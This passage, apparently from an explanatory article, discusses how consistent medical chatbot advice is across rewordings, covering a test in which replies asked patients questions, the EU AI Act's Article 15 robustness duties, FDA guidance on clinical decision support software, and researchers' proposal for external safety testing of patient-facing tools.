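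Chatbots could also ask for missing information, so that their advice depends less on what a patient mentions first. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 37% of free-form replies included a question for the patient, and 60% made the urgency depend on information the model did not yet have. The test ended after one reply, so it did not measure whether the final advice would have been more stable. The researchers propose conversations with scripted patient answers, which would make it possible to test this.

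### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article sets no maximum flip rate and requires no invariance tests. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. High-risk systems include software for triaging emergency patients and medical devices that need outside assessment. A general chatbot whose maker does not intend it for medical use may fall outside both groups.

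In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Its nonbinding guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains a legal exemption for certain software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must let them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients can't use this exemption, though whether a chatbot counts as a device also depends on its intended use. A doctor who reviews the basis for one recommendation may find a mistake in the reasoning, but would not learn that different wording would have produced different advice.

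The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health want patient-facing tools to pass external safety tests, similar to those for medical devices, before general release. Such tests could include irrelevant edits, relevant edits and repeated runs. Companies would have to repeat the tests after each major update, because a result for one version may not hold for the next.
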